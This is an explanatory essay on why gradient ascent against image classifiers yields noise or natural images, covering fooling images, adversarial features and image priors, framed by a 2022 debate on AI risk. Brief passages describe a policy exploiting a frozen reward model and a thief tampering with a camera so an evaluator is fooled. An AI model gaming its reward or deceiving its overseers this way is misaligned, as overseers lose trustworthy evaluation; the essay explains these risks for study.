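# Perceptually aligned gradients and generative priors: when optimizing against a classifier yields natural images and when it yields noise

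## The question and the terms it needs

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each category in its training data, such as "dog" or "face". It is normally used to score a given picture, but one can also hold the network fixed, pick a category, and adjust the pixels a little at a time to raise that category's score. With a standard classifier, meaning one trained only to label ordinary examples correctly, this produces an image that looks like noise to people but that the classifier scores very highly for the chosen category.

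Several methods can make the search end in a recognizable picture instead of noise. The simplest add a penalty for pixel patterns that photographs rarely contain. Others alter the classifier until its gradients are perceptually aligned, meaning that following them changes a picture in ways people recognize as moving toward the category. A third group leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a generative prior, a model of what pictures normally look like, to restrict the search to likely pictures or weight it toward them.

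Chatbot developers use the same arrangement for text. They take a language model that already writes fluently and train it to raise a score that another network assigns. Here too, the worry is that training might find text that scores well but is bad.

### The dispute over generated faces

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, August 2022) uses human faces to illustrate the problem. It lists gaps Grace saw in the argument that superhuman AI would threaten humanity's survival ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). One step in that argument holds that human values are fragile, meaning that if a description of what people want omits one component, optimizing hard for the rest gives a worthless result. Grace answered that human faces could be called fragile on the same grounds, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet systems that learn to produce faces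 do not leave out the nose. Her evidence was This Person Does Not Exist, a website that shows computer-generated portraits, nearly all of them unremarkable. If learning generally works this way, the complexity of a thing is weak evidence that a learned model of it will miss something important.

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit focused on the dangers of advanced AI, replied on Twitter, in part, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". When someone asked what he meant, he granted that AI systems can work out what a face is, but said that when asked for the most face-like thing possible, they produce something that is not very human.

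The argument for his reply is that a system that uses a learned score to choose among outcomes will pick the highest-scoring ones, and those may resemble nothing in the data that shaped the score. Someone who wants a really good essay, for example, wants the one that scores highest on her measure of quality, not the most probable one. (Taken literally, the most probable text is a single word or, after a correction for length, one word repeated.) Her measure therefore has to be accurate even for the essays it scores highest, which is much harder than being accurate for typical essays. A website full of normal faces is evidence only about the typical case.

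Others objected that nobody does what Soares had described. The portraits on the website came from StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two parts against each other, a generator that turns random numbers into pictures and a discriminator that learns to tell those pictures from real photographs. After training, the generator works alone. To get a face, one draws some random numbers and runs the generator once, without searching for a high score. One critic suggested that if "most face-like" means anything for such a system, it should mean the face the generator produces from its most probable input, in which every number is zero. He posted the picture that a later version, StyleGAN2-ADA, produces from that input, and it shows an ordinary face.

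A defender of Grace's analogy extended this argument to diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. He argued that however much computation goes into training or running such a model, the pictures become more realistic, not more grotesquely face-like. If an AI planned by similar means, a grotesque face would correspond to an unrealistic plan, which would simply fail. The dangerous failure would correspond to a flawless picture of the wrong thing, such as a corpse when someone had asked for a happy person. That danger arises when the scoring network is too weak for the generator it steers, and the natural remedy is to keep retraining the two together. He called it a strawman to assume that the scoring network stays frozen while everything else improves.

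Ege Erdil, a researcher who has worked at the forecasting organization Epoch, accepted the description of current practice and drew the opposite lesson. He argued that people avoid freezing the discriminator and searching for the picture it scores highest because they know that picture would be unrealistic. For him, the example showed what happens when a powerful optimizer is applied to a model that is unreliable away from its training data. GANs and diffusion models avoid the problem by staying close to that data, and he thought this restriction would also keep a system from finding plans better than any a person would think of. He added that a face generator that fails once in a million tries does no harm and can be corrected afterwards, but that good average behaviour is much less reassuring when a single failure could be a catastrophe.

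Nobody in the exchange denied that sampling from a generator works, or claimed that climbing a discriminator's score would produce a good portrait, although the people who predicted a horrible one had not run the experiment for the occasion. The two camps disagreed about which is the better guide to future AI, sampling from a learned distribution or searching for whatever a learned score ranks highest. Training a fluent language model against a learned score combines elements of both, so neither half of the analogy settles that case alone.

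### Scores, gradients and starting points

Much of the argument above was a misunderstanding, because "optimizing for faces" can refer to several procedures. Distinguishing them requires a few terms.

A picture $x$ is a list of pixel values, and $s(x)$ is the score a classifier gives it in one category. The gradient of the score with respect to the input, $\nabla_x s(x)$, has one entry per pixel value, which is the rate at which the score changes as that value increases and the others stay fixed. For example, if a picture has only two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and the score is $s = 2x_1 - x_2$, then the gradient is $(2, -1)$, so the score rises when the first pixel is brightened or the second is darkened. Gradient ascent repeatedly adds a small multiple of the gradient to the picture. Starting at $(0.5, 0.5)$, where the score is 0.5, adding one tenth of the gradient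 gives $(0.7, 0.4)$, where the score is 1.0.

A real classifier takes a much larger input than this toy. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 entries. The gradient also changes from picture to picture, so the procedure has to recompute it at each step. Ordinary training uses the same kind of calculation but holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the network's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour). People often maximize the logit, the raw score that the network produces before converting its scores into probabilities. The logit can keep rising long after the probability has come close to its maximum of 1.

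Where the search starts and how far it may go also matter. A perturbed image is an existing picture plus a small change, $x + \delta$, with a limit on the size of $\delta$. One common limit lets each pixel value move by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If the search starts from a photograph of a dog and looks within that limit for the change that most raises the score for "cat", the classifier may label the result "cat" while people still see the same dog. The altered image looks natural because the photograph did, so its appearance reveals almost nothing about the gradient. An image synthesized from scratch starts from flat grey or random noise and may end up anywhere. If such a search produces something like a dog, the dog must have come from the classifier or from whatever else guided the search.

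### Generators, reward models and policies

A generator is a trained network $G$ that turns a vector $z$ of numbers, called latents, into a picture $G(z)$ or some other output. StyleGAN takes 512 latents, and its best-known face model produces a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, or a little over three million values. During training, the latents are drawn from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, which is why the all-zero vector in the dispute counts as the most probable input. Each new draw produces a different face, and moving gradually from one latent vector to another changes the first face into the second through intermediate faces.

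A reward model does for open-ended outputs roughly what a classifier does for categories: it is a network trained to predict human ratings, which then serves as the score. The ratings are often comparisons. A person reads two summaries of the same article and marks the better one, and training adjusts the network so that the preferred summary tends to receive the higher number. In the usual formulation the difference between the two numbers fixes the predicted probability of the person's choice,

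$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

so that rewards of 1.2 and 0.2 correspond to a 73 percent chance that the reader prefers the first. The network learns from the pairs that people compared, and it will still return a number for text unlike any of them.

A policy is a model whose outputs are treated as actions and whose weights are trained to increase a reward. For example, a chatbot in training assigns probabilities to possible replies to a question, and training shifts probability toward the replies with higher rewards. If there were only two possible replies, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the policy gave the first a probability of 0.3, its expected reward would be 0.3. Training might raise that to 0.9. Training changes the model rather than editing a particular reply, so it affects every reply the model gives later.

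The last term, edge instantiation, refers to the contested claim that the highest-scoring solution to a stated goal tends to be an extreme case that the goal's author did not intend. The standard illustration also concerns faces and predates the dispute over portraits. Bill Hibbard had proposed machines that would learn to recognize human happiness from expressions, voices and body language, and would then adopt that happiness as their own goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence whose goal was "smiles" would fill the reachable universe with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard thought this absurd, because a machine that advanced would recognize expressions better than people do and would not mistake a tiny drawing for a happy person.

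The two-pixel classifier shows when the claim holds. Its score rises steadily in one direction, so it is highest at a corner of the space of possible pictures, $(1, 0)$, where one pixel is fully bright and the other fully dark. If the score peaked at medium brightness instead, the highest-scoring picture would be unremarkable. Experiments are needed to determine how closely learned scores resemble each case.

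### Pixels, latents and weights

Three different things can change while a score rises. In the plainest case the search changes the pixels,

$$\max_x \; s(x),$$

and any picture at all is within reach, including the vast majority that look like nothing. Soares's challenge, read literally, asks for the solution to this problem with "face" as the category.

A search over latents keeps the same score and puts a generator in front of it:

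$$\max_z \; s(G(z)).$$

The generator's weights stay fixed, so the search can reach only images the generator can produce. For a face model with sensible latents, those are mostly faces. The all-zero StyleGAN portrait also involves latents, but it is not an example of this procedure. It maximizes the probability of the input and uses no face score, so each side could regard it as irrelevant to the other's argument.

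Training the weights, written $\theta$, is different again. Here the aim is a high average score over everything the generator produces:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_z\,[\,s(G_\theta(z))\,].$$

Training a chatbot against a reward model has this form, with the prompt and the random choice of words taking the place of $z$. The search is no longer limited to what the original model could produce, because training changes the model itself. The original model is the starting point, and developers often add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from the original model's. One participant in the 2022 exchange had this version in mind when he predicted that a GAN generator would begin to produce strange, inhuman pictures if it kept training after the discriminator had stopped. He connected this to reinforcement learning, where a policy can keep learning to exploit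 a scoring network that is no longer updated.

### Two questions about any result

Whatever the search changed, whether the output looks natural is independent of whether its score is accurate. A noise picture with a high face score looks unnatural, and its score is wrong. The realistic corpse looks natural, but a high score for "happy person" would be wrong. No camera would produce a cubist portrait, but a classifier that detected a face in it would be correct. An adversarial optimum is an input or output that scores very highly on a learned score but lacks the property the score is meant to measure, so the term covers the noise and the corpse but not the portrait.

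Erdil and the person he was debating came to agree that faces are a special case in this respect. People judge pictures of faces almost without error, and it is hard to imagine a picture that looks like a face to everyone but is not a picture of one. For faces, then, making the output look right is nearly the same as making the score right. This is not true of other goals. If the task is to keep a diamond safe in a locked room and the evaluator sees only a camera feed, a thief can take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the feed still shows it.

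## Why gradient ascent on pixels produces noise

The search that Soares's challenge calls for is gradient ascent on pixels. From some starting picture $x_0$, it repeats a single update:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \nabla_x s(x_t).$$

Researchers choose the step size $\epsilon$ by trial and error and stop when the score passes a threshold or after a fixed number of steps. The rule has no term that favors natural-looking images. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) includes a typical run on CaffeNet, a photograph classifier. The run starts from random static and increases the score for "bell pepper". The result is a different pattern of static, with brightness changing sharply from pixel to pixel, which the network classifies as a bell pepper.

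### Fooling images

Five years earlier, the same three researchers had made such pictures famous in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which called them fooling images. They produced them for two standard classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Most of the images came from an evolutionary search, which uses no gradients. It mutates images at random and keeps the one the classifier scores highest in each category. When every pixel could mutate separately, each run against the digit classifier took fewer than 50 generations to find static that the network labelled as each of the ten digits with 99.99 percent confidence. The search was less successful against the ImageNet classifier, where median confidence was only 21.59 percent after 20,000 generations, though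 45 categories had images above 99 percent.

The researchers then switched to an encoding in which a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produces regular, repetitive patterns. The median confidence reached 88.11 percent after 5,000 generations. Many of the patterns contained a fragment of the right object. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons, but neither object would have been recognizable without a hint. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already bred some recognizable pictures by hand with the same encoding, and the researchers had hoped their search would find more.

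Gradient ascent on pixels, starting from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise, produced a third kind of fooling image. These images reached 99.99 percent confidence but were again mostly unrecognizable. Random mutation can also produce static, so the gradient cannot be the only cause. The classifier gives high scores to a great many images that depict nothing.

One possible remedy is to keep retraining the classifier on the images that fool it. Nguyen and colleagues tried this by adding a category for fooling images. It failed on digits, where after 15 rounds evolutionary search still found unrecognizable images that the network classified with 99.99 percent confidence. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence in evolved images from 88.1 to 11.7 percent. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable PicBreeder images into the new category, so it had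 partly learned to detect the style of the encoding. A search that produced images in a different style might have fooled it more often.

### Recent vision models

Recent evidence that the problem persists in models larger than AlexNet-era classifiers mostly concerns CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2021 and that many later systems build on. CLIP turns a picture and a caption into vectors and scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that white noise scores about 0.25 against a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", only slightly below the score of about 0.3 that natural images typically get.

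The same work used gradient ascent on 32 by 32 colour images, which have 3,072 pixel values, to explore the set of inputs that score well above the natural range. It estimated the set's dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways an input can vary without leaving the set. CLIP's high-scoring set had about a hundred times as many dimensions as the natural images did, a mismatch similar to that of ordinary image classifiers. If pictures of cats varied in 20 independent ways, for example, the inputs that CLIP scores very highly as cats would vary in about 2,000. Almost all of these high-scoring inputs must therefore lie away from natural pictures. CLIP thus behaves like earlier classifiers in this respect, but the result does not show how the image encoders in the newest commercial systems behave.

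The result does not always look like static, however. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) optimized perturbations that were each meant to mislead CLIP models on any picture, and most of them resembled buildings. The categories CLIP predicted often had nothing to do with buildings, so even a recognizable pattern can be a poor guide to its effect on the score. The appearance of a perturbation also depends on the search method. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026), several gradient methods produced noise-like changes to photographs, while two others, CW and DeepFool, produced changes that followed the edges of objects.

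### A score with two directions

Nguyen and colleagues suggested that this happens because a standard classifier learns only $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given a picture, and not $p(x)$, how likely the picture itself is. In their account, the classifier divides the input space into regions, and a region may be far larger than the part of it that training pictures occupy. An input deep inside the region can therefore score highly even if it is far from any photograph.

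A small example shows why the search goes there. Natural pictures lie near the data manifold, a thin, low-dimensional part of the input space. Suppose that $u$ measures movement along the manifold, say toward a more dog-like dog, that $v$ measures movement off it, and that the score is

$$s = 1 \cdot u + 10 \cdot v.$$

Every training picture has $v = 0$, so the coefficient 10 never affects a prediction during training. The classifier would fit the data equally well with a coefficient of 0 or $-10$.

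Gradient ascent moves mostly along $v$. The gradient is $(1, 10)$, so a step with $\epsilon = 0.1$ raises $u$ by 0.1 and $v$ by 1. The score rises by $0.1 + 10 = 10.1$, and about 99 percent of that gain comes from $v$. The slope along $v$ is only ten times as steep as the slope along $u$, but $v$ contributes a hundred times as much, because the step goes ten times as far along $v$ and each unit of distance raises the score ten times as much. After ten such steps, the picture is slightly more dog-like and has moved 10 units away from anything a camera would record.

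Off-manifold slopes can dominate the gradient without being steep, because there are so many off-manifold directions. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 216 of the 3,072 directions in pixel space account for 95 percent of the variation among images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. If a score had the same slope in every direction, the other 2,856 directions would supply 93 percent of the gain from a gradient step.

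This also suggests why the result looks like static. Making an ear longer requires many pixels to change together, but most directions in pixel space change each pixel independently of its neighbours.

### Where the off-manifold slope comes from

The example assumed a slope of 10 in a direction without data. Melamed and colleagues showed how ordinary training can leave such slopes in place. They analysed a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons, trained on data that lie exactly in a flat subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space, with $\ell$ dimensions perpendicular to it. Each training update adds a multiple of some training input to a neuron's weights. Every input lies in the subspace, so every update does too, and the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. The off-manifold part of the gradient in this model is therefore a sum of random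 vectors.

It is also large. For an input that activates $k$ of the $m$ neurons, the length of the perpendicular part of the gradient is, with high probability, at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}.$$

If half the neurons are active and 90 percent of the directions lie outside the subspace, the slope is about 0.47, regardless of the number of pixels. A change of length 2 then moves the output by about 1. That change is small compared with an input of 3,072 entries of size around 1, which has a length of about 55.

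A steep slope at one point does not guarantee that a small change will flip the label, so Melamed and colleagues proved separately that such a change exists for networks with many fewer neurons than off-manifold dimensions. A single direction perpendicular to the data subspace can flip the label of any input in it, though the required distance varies by input. They also showed that the slope shrinks if training starts from smaller weights or penalizes large ones. When they trained a three-layer network on handwritten digits from smaller starting weights, flipping a label took a larger change than before off the data subspace, but about the same change within it.

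The proofs do not cover deep networks or curved manifolds, and natural images do not lie in any flat subspace. The bound also gives a minimum for the off-manifold slope without comparing it to the on-manifold slope, so it does not imply the ten-to-one ratio in the example. For real classifiers, one has to measure that ratio, which requires a model of the manifold, such as a generator.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, gave a different reason to distrust these gradients, one that does not depend on where the data lie. A classifier turns its logits $f_i$ into probabilities with the softmax function,

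$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}.$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, $e^{g(x)}$. With two categories, for example, logits of 3 and 1 give the first a probability of 88 percent, and so do logits of 53 and 51. The training loss also stays the same, but the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla_x g$. If $g$ is a hundred times the brightness of the top-left pixel, gradient ascent on the "dog" logit will mostly brighten that pixel.

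This argument is exact, but it applies only to logits. Adding $g$ does not change the gradient of the log-probability, and the gradient-ascent fooling images of 2014 came from maximizing a probability, so an arbitrary $g$ cannot explain them. Srinivas and Fleuret had a weaker result for the loss, which is that a tiny, rapidly oscillating ripple can change its gradient a great deal while hardly changing the loss itself. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites their work as a reason to steer image generators with adversarially trained classifiers. The cancellation alone does not support that choice, because adversarial training also normally uses a softmax loss, which leaves the logits just as free to shift.

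Srinivas and Fleuret trained several versions of one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and ran gradient ascent on the logits of each. They then measured how often a separately trained classifier assigned the resulting images to the intended category. The ordinary network was 78.0 percent accurate on real pictures, and the classifier assigned 59.5 percent of its images to the intended category. A version with a penalty on large input gradients was slightly less accurate, at 76.6 percent, but 80.1 percent of its images were classified as intended. Another version, trained to make its logits a worse guide to how likely a picture is, was 74.9 percent accurate, but only 16.4 percent of its images were classified as intended. Networks with similar accuracy on photographs can evidently produce very different images under gradient ascent, although none of the images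 here looked realistic. The ordinary network's logits also tended to rise when the researchers added random noise to real pictures.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Training may have produced the off-manifold slope because it helps classification, rather than by accident as assumed so far. Natural pictures do vary slightly in the directions treated as empty in the example. Suppose that $v$ is $+0.1$ in every picture of a dog and $-0.1$ in every picture of a cat, a difference too faint to see. A slope of 10 turns this into a contribution of $+1$ or $-1$, which is useful evidence, so training will favour that slope.

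Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that much of classifiers' sensitivity to tiny perturbations has this origin. They defined a feature as any function $f$ that takes a picture $x$ and returns a number. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, $\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0$, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$, $\mathbb{E}[\,\min_\delta y f(x + \delta)\,] > 0$. In the example, $v$ is useful but not robust, because a change of 0.2 turns the dog's value into the cat's.

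To test the idea, they took each training picture in CIFAR-10, chose a wrong category, and perturbed the picture slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to that category. They then relabelled the picture to match. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with a dog still visible in a picture labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on this set alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. When they had chosen the wrong categories at random, the new classifier scored 63.3 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the ten categories.

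A stricter version gave all images in a category the same wrong label, so that all dogs might be labeled cats. A classifier that learned from the visible content would get almost every test picture wrong. The new classifier scored 43.7 percent, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for real photographs.

One objection was that the perturbed images only transferred the first network's behaviour to the new one, whether or not that behaviour was useful. Ilyas and colleagues addressed this in their reply to *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a comment on their work. They pointed out that the effect persists when the new network has a different architecture, so the new network cannot be copying the first one's weights. They added that a network could not have learned to classify real photographs from perturbations that contained no useful features.

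Their better evidence came from a critic. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one network but not others trained in the same way, and a classifier trained on those learned nothing that carried over to real pictures. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments:

| Training set | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | ImageNet subset, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues |
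|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Perturbed, random wrong label | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Perturbed, fixed wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |
| Random wrong label, fools one network only | – | – | 11.3% |
| Fixed wrong label, fools one network only | – | – | 7.8% |

The relabelling experiment shows that at least some of these perturbations are more than quirks of a particular network. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that it does not show that all of them are features. The bottom two rows give clear examples of perturbations that are not. The experiment also used small changes to photographs, not images made from scratch.

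The proportion of each kind depends on the size of the perturbation. Crawford and colleagues attacked a standard network and checked whether four others, identical except for their random starting weights, also changed their predictions. When each pixel could change by up to 3 steps out of 255, 39.6 percent of the successful perturbations had almost no effect on the other networks. This share fell to 14.5 percent at 5 steps and 0.2 percent at 8 steps. The result is evidence against leftover starting weights being the main cause of the larger perturbations, since those weights differ between networks. It is weaker evidence for useful features, because similar networks might also make the same arbitrary errors on images unlike the training data.

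Images made from scratch transfer only partly between networks. Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterned images against one ImageNet network and tested them on another that differed only in its starting weights. The two networks gave the same label to about 64 percent of the images, but both were more than 99 percent confident for only about 6 percent. Much of what the search finds is therefore shared between networks, but the extreme scores are largely specific to the network under attack.

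A long search ends in an adversarial optimum whichever account is right. In the example, ten steps take $v$ to about 10, a hundred times its value in any photograph. Even if $v = 0.1$ is good evidence of a dog, the training data don't show what $v = 10$ would mean. The accounts differ on what is lost by suppressing the noise. A classifier loses nothing by ignoring $v$ if it is always zero in real pictures, but if $v$ carries information, forcing the search toward cleaner pictures hides part of what the classifier relies on. Ilyas and colleagues raised this objection to visualization methods that build in assumptions about how images should look.

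## Hand-built image priors in feature visualization

Feature visualization means synthesizing an input that strongly activates a chosen neuron or class, in order to see what the network responds to. An image that looks like static is of little use for this, so researchers add assumptions about how pictures normally look. The simplest assumptions are hand-built, meaning that a person writes them as a formula or rule instead of having a second network learn them. Some of them change which image scores highest, while others change only the route the search takes toward it. The route still affects the result because every search stops after a limited number of steps.

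### Penalties and random shifts

A direct way to discourage static is to subtract a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, so that the search maximizes $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, used a version of total variation, which for a grey picture is

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} \left[ (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 \right]^{\beta/2}.$$

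The exponent $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty favors gradual changes over sharp ones. Suppose brightness rises by 1 along a row of pixels. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 1 whether the rise happens in a single jump or in ten steps of 0.1. With $\beta = 2$, the penalty is still 1 for the jump but only 0.1 for the ten steps combined. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed a photograph from a network's internal activations, $\beta = 1$ left isolated spikes in the picture, while $\beta = 2$ removed them but blurred everything else.

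In the earlier example, where the score was $u + 10v$ and $v$ measured movement off the data manifold, a penalty of $50v^2$ would stop the search at $v = 0.1$. But nobody can write down $v$ for real pictures, so the penalty has to measure roughness instead. It therefore suppresses fur and sharp edges along with the static, and does little about smooth off-manifold patterns. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, noted that blurring the picture at every step amounts to a similar penalty and has the same drawback. An edge-preserving filter helps slightly.

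Random shifts and rotations change the objective in another way. The search now maximizes an average over transformations $\tau$,

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\,[\,s(\tau(x))\,],$$

which in practice means transforming the picture at random before computing each gradient. Suppose a fine checkerboard adds 10 to the score in one position and subtracts 10 when it moves by one pixel. Its average contribution is zero, so the search has no reason to build it. An ear that raises the score in either position keeps its full value. In the recipe of Olah and colleagues, each step shifts the picture by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 percent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. A pattern that raises the score after all of these changes can still survive, whether or not it means anything to a person.

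### Taking a different path

Any picture is a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine stripes, and in photographs the broad waves are much stronger. Olah and colleagues stored the picture as a list of wave coefficients $z$ and multiplied each by a fixed weight $w$, large for broad waves and small for fine ones. They treated colours similarly, to remove the correlations between red, green and blue. In this representation, called the decorrelated Fourier basis, gradient ascent adjusts $z$ instead of the pixels.

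For a single coefficient with $x = wz$, the slope with respect to $z$ is $w$ times the slope with respect to $x$. Converting the step back into a change in $x$ multiplies it by $w$ again, so plain gradient ascent moves $x$ by

$$\Delta x = \epsilon \, w^2 \, \frac{\partial s}{\partial x}.$$

If $u$ has a weight of 1 and $v$ a weight of 0.1, a step with $\epsilon = 0.1$ raises $u$ by 0.1, as before, but raises $v$ by only 0.01 instead of 1. The weights don't change any picture's score, so the highest-scoring picture stays the same, but the search approaches its noisy part a hundred times more slowly.

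Olah and colleagues were unsure whether the new basis only speeds up the search or also leads it to a different local maximum. Their pictures kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so the search had not yet converged. On the other hand, the new basis seemed to reduce fine patterns even without any other regularizer. Most of their runs stopped after 2,560 steps, and if the search moves slowly enough in some direction, stopping it at a fixed point has almost the same effect as blocking that direction.

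The Fourier method limits fine waves less well on deeper networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes a picture as a grid of patches. Ten images were made for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and they had far more energy in the fine waves than photographs have. Older networks such as VGG did not show this excess.

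### Fixing the strength of every wave

Fel and colleagues replaced the weights with a hard constraint. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. Their method, magnitude-constrained optimization (MACO), sets every magnitude $r$ to its average over ImageNet photographs and searches only over the phases $\varphi$:

$$\max_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\,s\left(\tau\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right)\right)\right],$$

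where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels. Unlike a change of basis, this removes pictures from the search altogether. Static with too much fine detail is out of reach however long the search runs. The choice of phase follows experiments in which people proved more sensitive to changes in phase than in magnitude.

MACO's results depend on random cropping and added noise as well as on the constraint. When Fel and colleagues removed both steps on one transformer, the logit rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but FID, a measure of how far a set of images is from real photographs, worsened from 208 to 325. The less natural images thus received higher logits, even though all the images had the magnitudes of an average photograph.

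In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found that networks often misclassify the images MACO makes by maximizing one of their own logits. The five networks they tested assigned between 9 and 66 percent of these images to the intended category, and the Fourier method did worse on four of the five. Misclassification is possible because a search that raises one logit can raise another even more. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Fel and colleagues, who reported that six other networks correctly classified between 48 and 97 percent of MACO images. The two studies probably also used different image sizes.

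Görgün and colleagues' method, VITAL, optimizes an image to match the activations of real photographs instead of maximizing an activation. It records how strongly each channel in several layers responds to photographs of the target category, then adjusts a new image until its responses have a similar distribution. This penalizes repeated eyes or feathers, which produce more strong responses than a photograph would. When images were optimized against ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, it assigned 99.9 percent of them to the intended category. A separate CLIP model recognized 67 percent of them, compared with 69 percent of real photographs.

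### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, used hand-built priors to produce whole scenes from text descriptions, with standard CLIP models and no generator. They wrote the image as a sum of components at different resolutions:

$$I = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\tanh\left(\sum_r \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\right).$$

Each $P_r$ is an $r$×$r$ colour image, with sizes from 1×1 to 224×224 pixels. The formula enlarges each image to full size, adds them up, and uses tanh to squeeze the total into the range from 0 to 1.

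Each step builds the image from its current components, makes 32 copies, shifts each by up to 56 pixels in each direction, and adds random pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The working image is 336 pixels wide so that the shifts never run off its edge. Three CLIP models score every copy against the description, and the procedure combines the gradients of these scores to update all the components at once. Fort and Whitaker ran it for 100 steps, which takes seconds on one graphics processor.

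Splitting the image into a sum of components leaves every image possible, because the largest component could form any picture by itself. Like the Fourier basis, the split changes the path that optimization takes. A value in the 1×1 component affects all 50,176 pixel positions, and its gradient is the sum of theirs. If brightening any pixel raises the score at a rate of 0.001, the sum is about 50. If half the pixels have a slope of 0.001 and half $-0.001$, as in static, the sum is zero. Broad changes therefore happen quickly when many pixels' gradients have the same sign, and static can grow only through the finer components. The shifts and the noise do change the objective, and so does averaging over three models, since a pattern that exploits one model may not work on the others.

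The ablation compares three images. Plain gradient ascent on pixels gave static. Adding the shifts, the noise and the three models gave some structure but no coherent picture. Adding the sum of resolutions as well gave a recognizable one. Fort and Whitaker wrote that neither the sum nor the random changes were enough alone, but the ablation doesn't include an image made with only the sum.

They also reported that the power of the waves at frequency $f$ in a generated image falls roughly as $1/f^2$, as it does in natural images. This is a weak test of naturalness because power depends only on magnitude. A photograph with its phases scrambled passes the test but looks like smoke, and MACO images have natural magnitudes by design.

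The remaining evidence is mostly example images, including volcanoes, flags and winter views of Cambridge, with no human ratings or failure rates. Fort and Whitaker acknowledged that quality varied between runs and prompts. One CLIP model was usually enough, but some models made very poor generators for no reason they could identify. This counts against their suggestion that every discriminative model has some latent ability to generate images.

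Their central observation has some independent support. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that optimizing an image to match a text prompt with standard CLIP mainly produced noise, but optimizing many altered copies together could produce meaningful images. CLIP models trained to resist small perturbations produced clearly better images.

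### What the classifier contributes

The volcano and the Cambridge street came from the same sum, the same shifts and the same kind of noise. None of these contains information about volcanoes, so the volcano must have come from CLIP. The prior accounts for the smooth shading and the lack of static, and it also selects which of CLIP's many high-scoring pictures the search reaches. Fort and Whitaker's reconstructions roughly show what CLIP and the prior each contribute. They reduced a photograph from 150,528 numbers to a CLIP vector of 512, then searched for an image with the same vector. Two attempts on the same photograph produced the same main objects and style but different details, so the details probably came from chance and from the prior.

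Stronger priors make it harder to separate the prior's contribution from the classifier's. VITAL compares the optimized image with photographs of the category, so a recognizable bird may reflect those photographs as well as the network. A learned generator contributes even more, because it can produce a bird without the classifier.

A high score also does not guarantee the right content. Fort and Whitaker had to give the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight because CLIP otherwise tended to give higher scores to images that spelled out the prompt. A clean image of the word "volcano" may match the prompt well without showing a volcano.

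Ilyas and colleagues' objection to cleaned-up pictures applies here too. Fel and colleagues conceded that an informative visualization might need to depart from the spectrum of natural images.

### Whether the images help people predict a network

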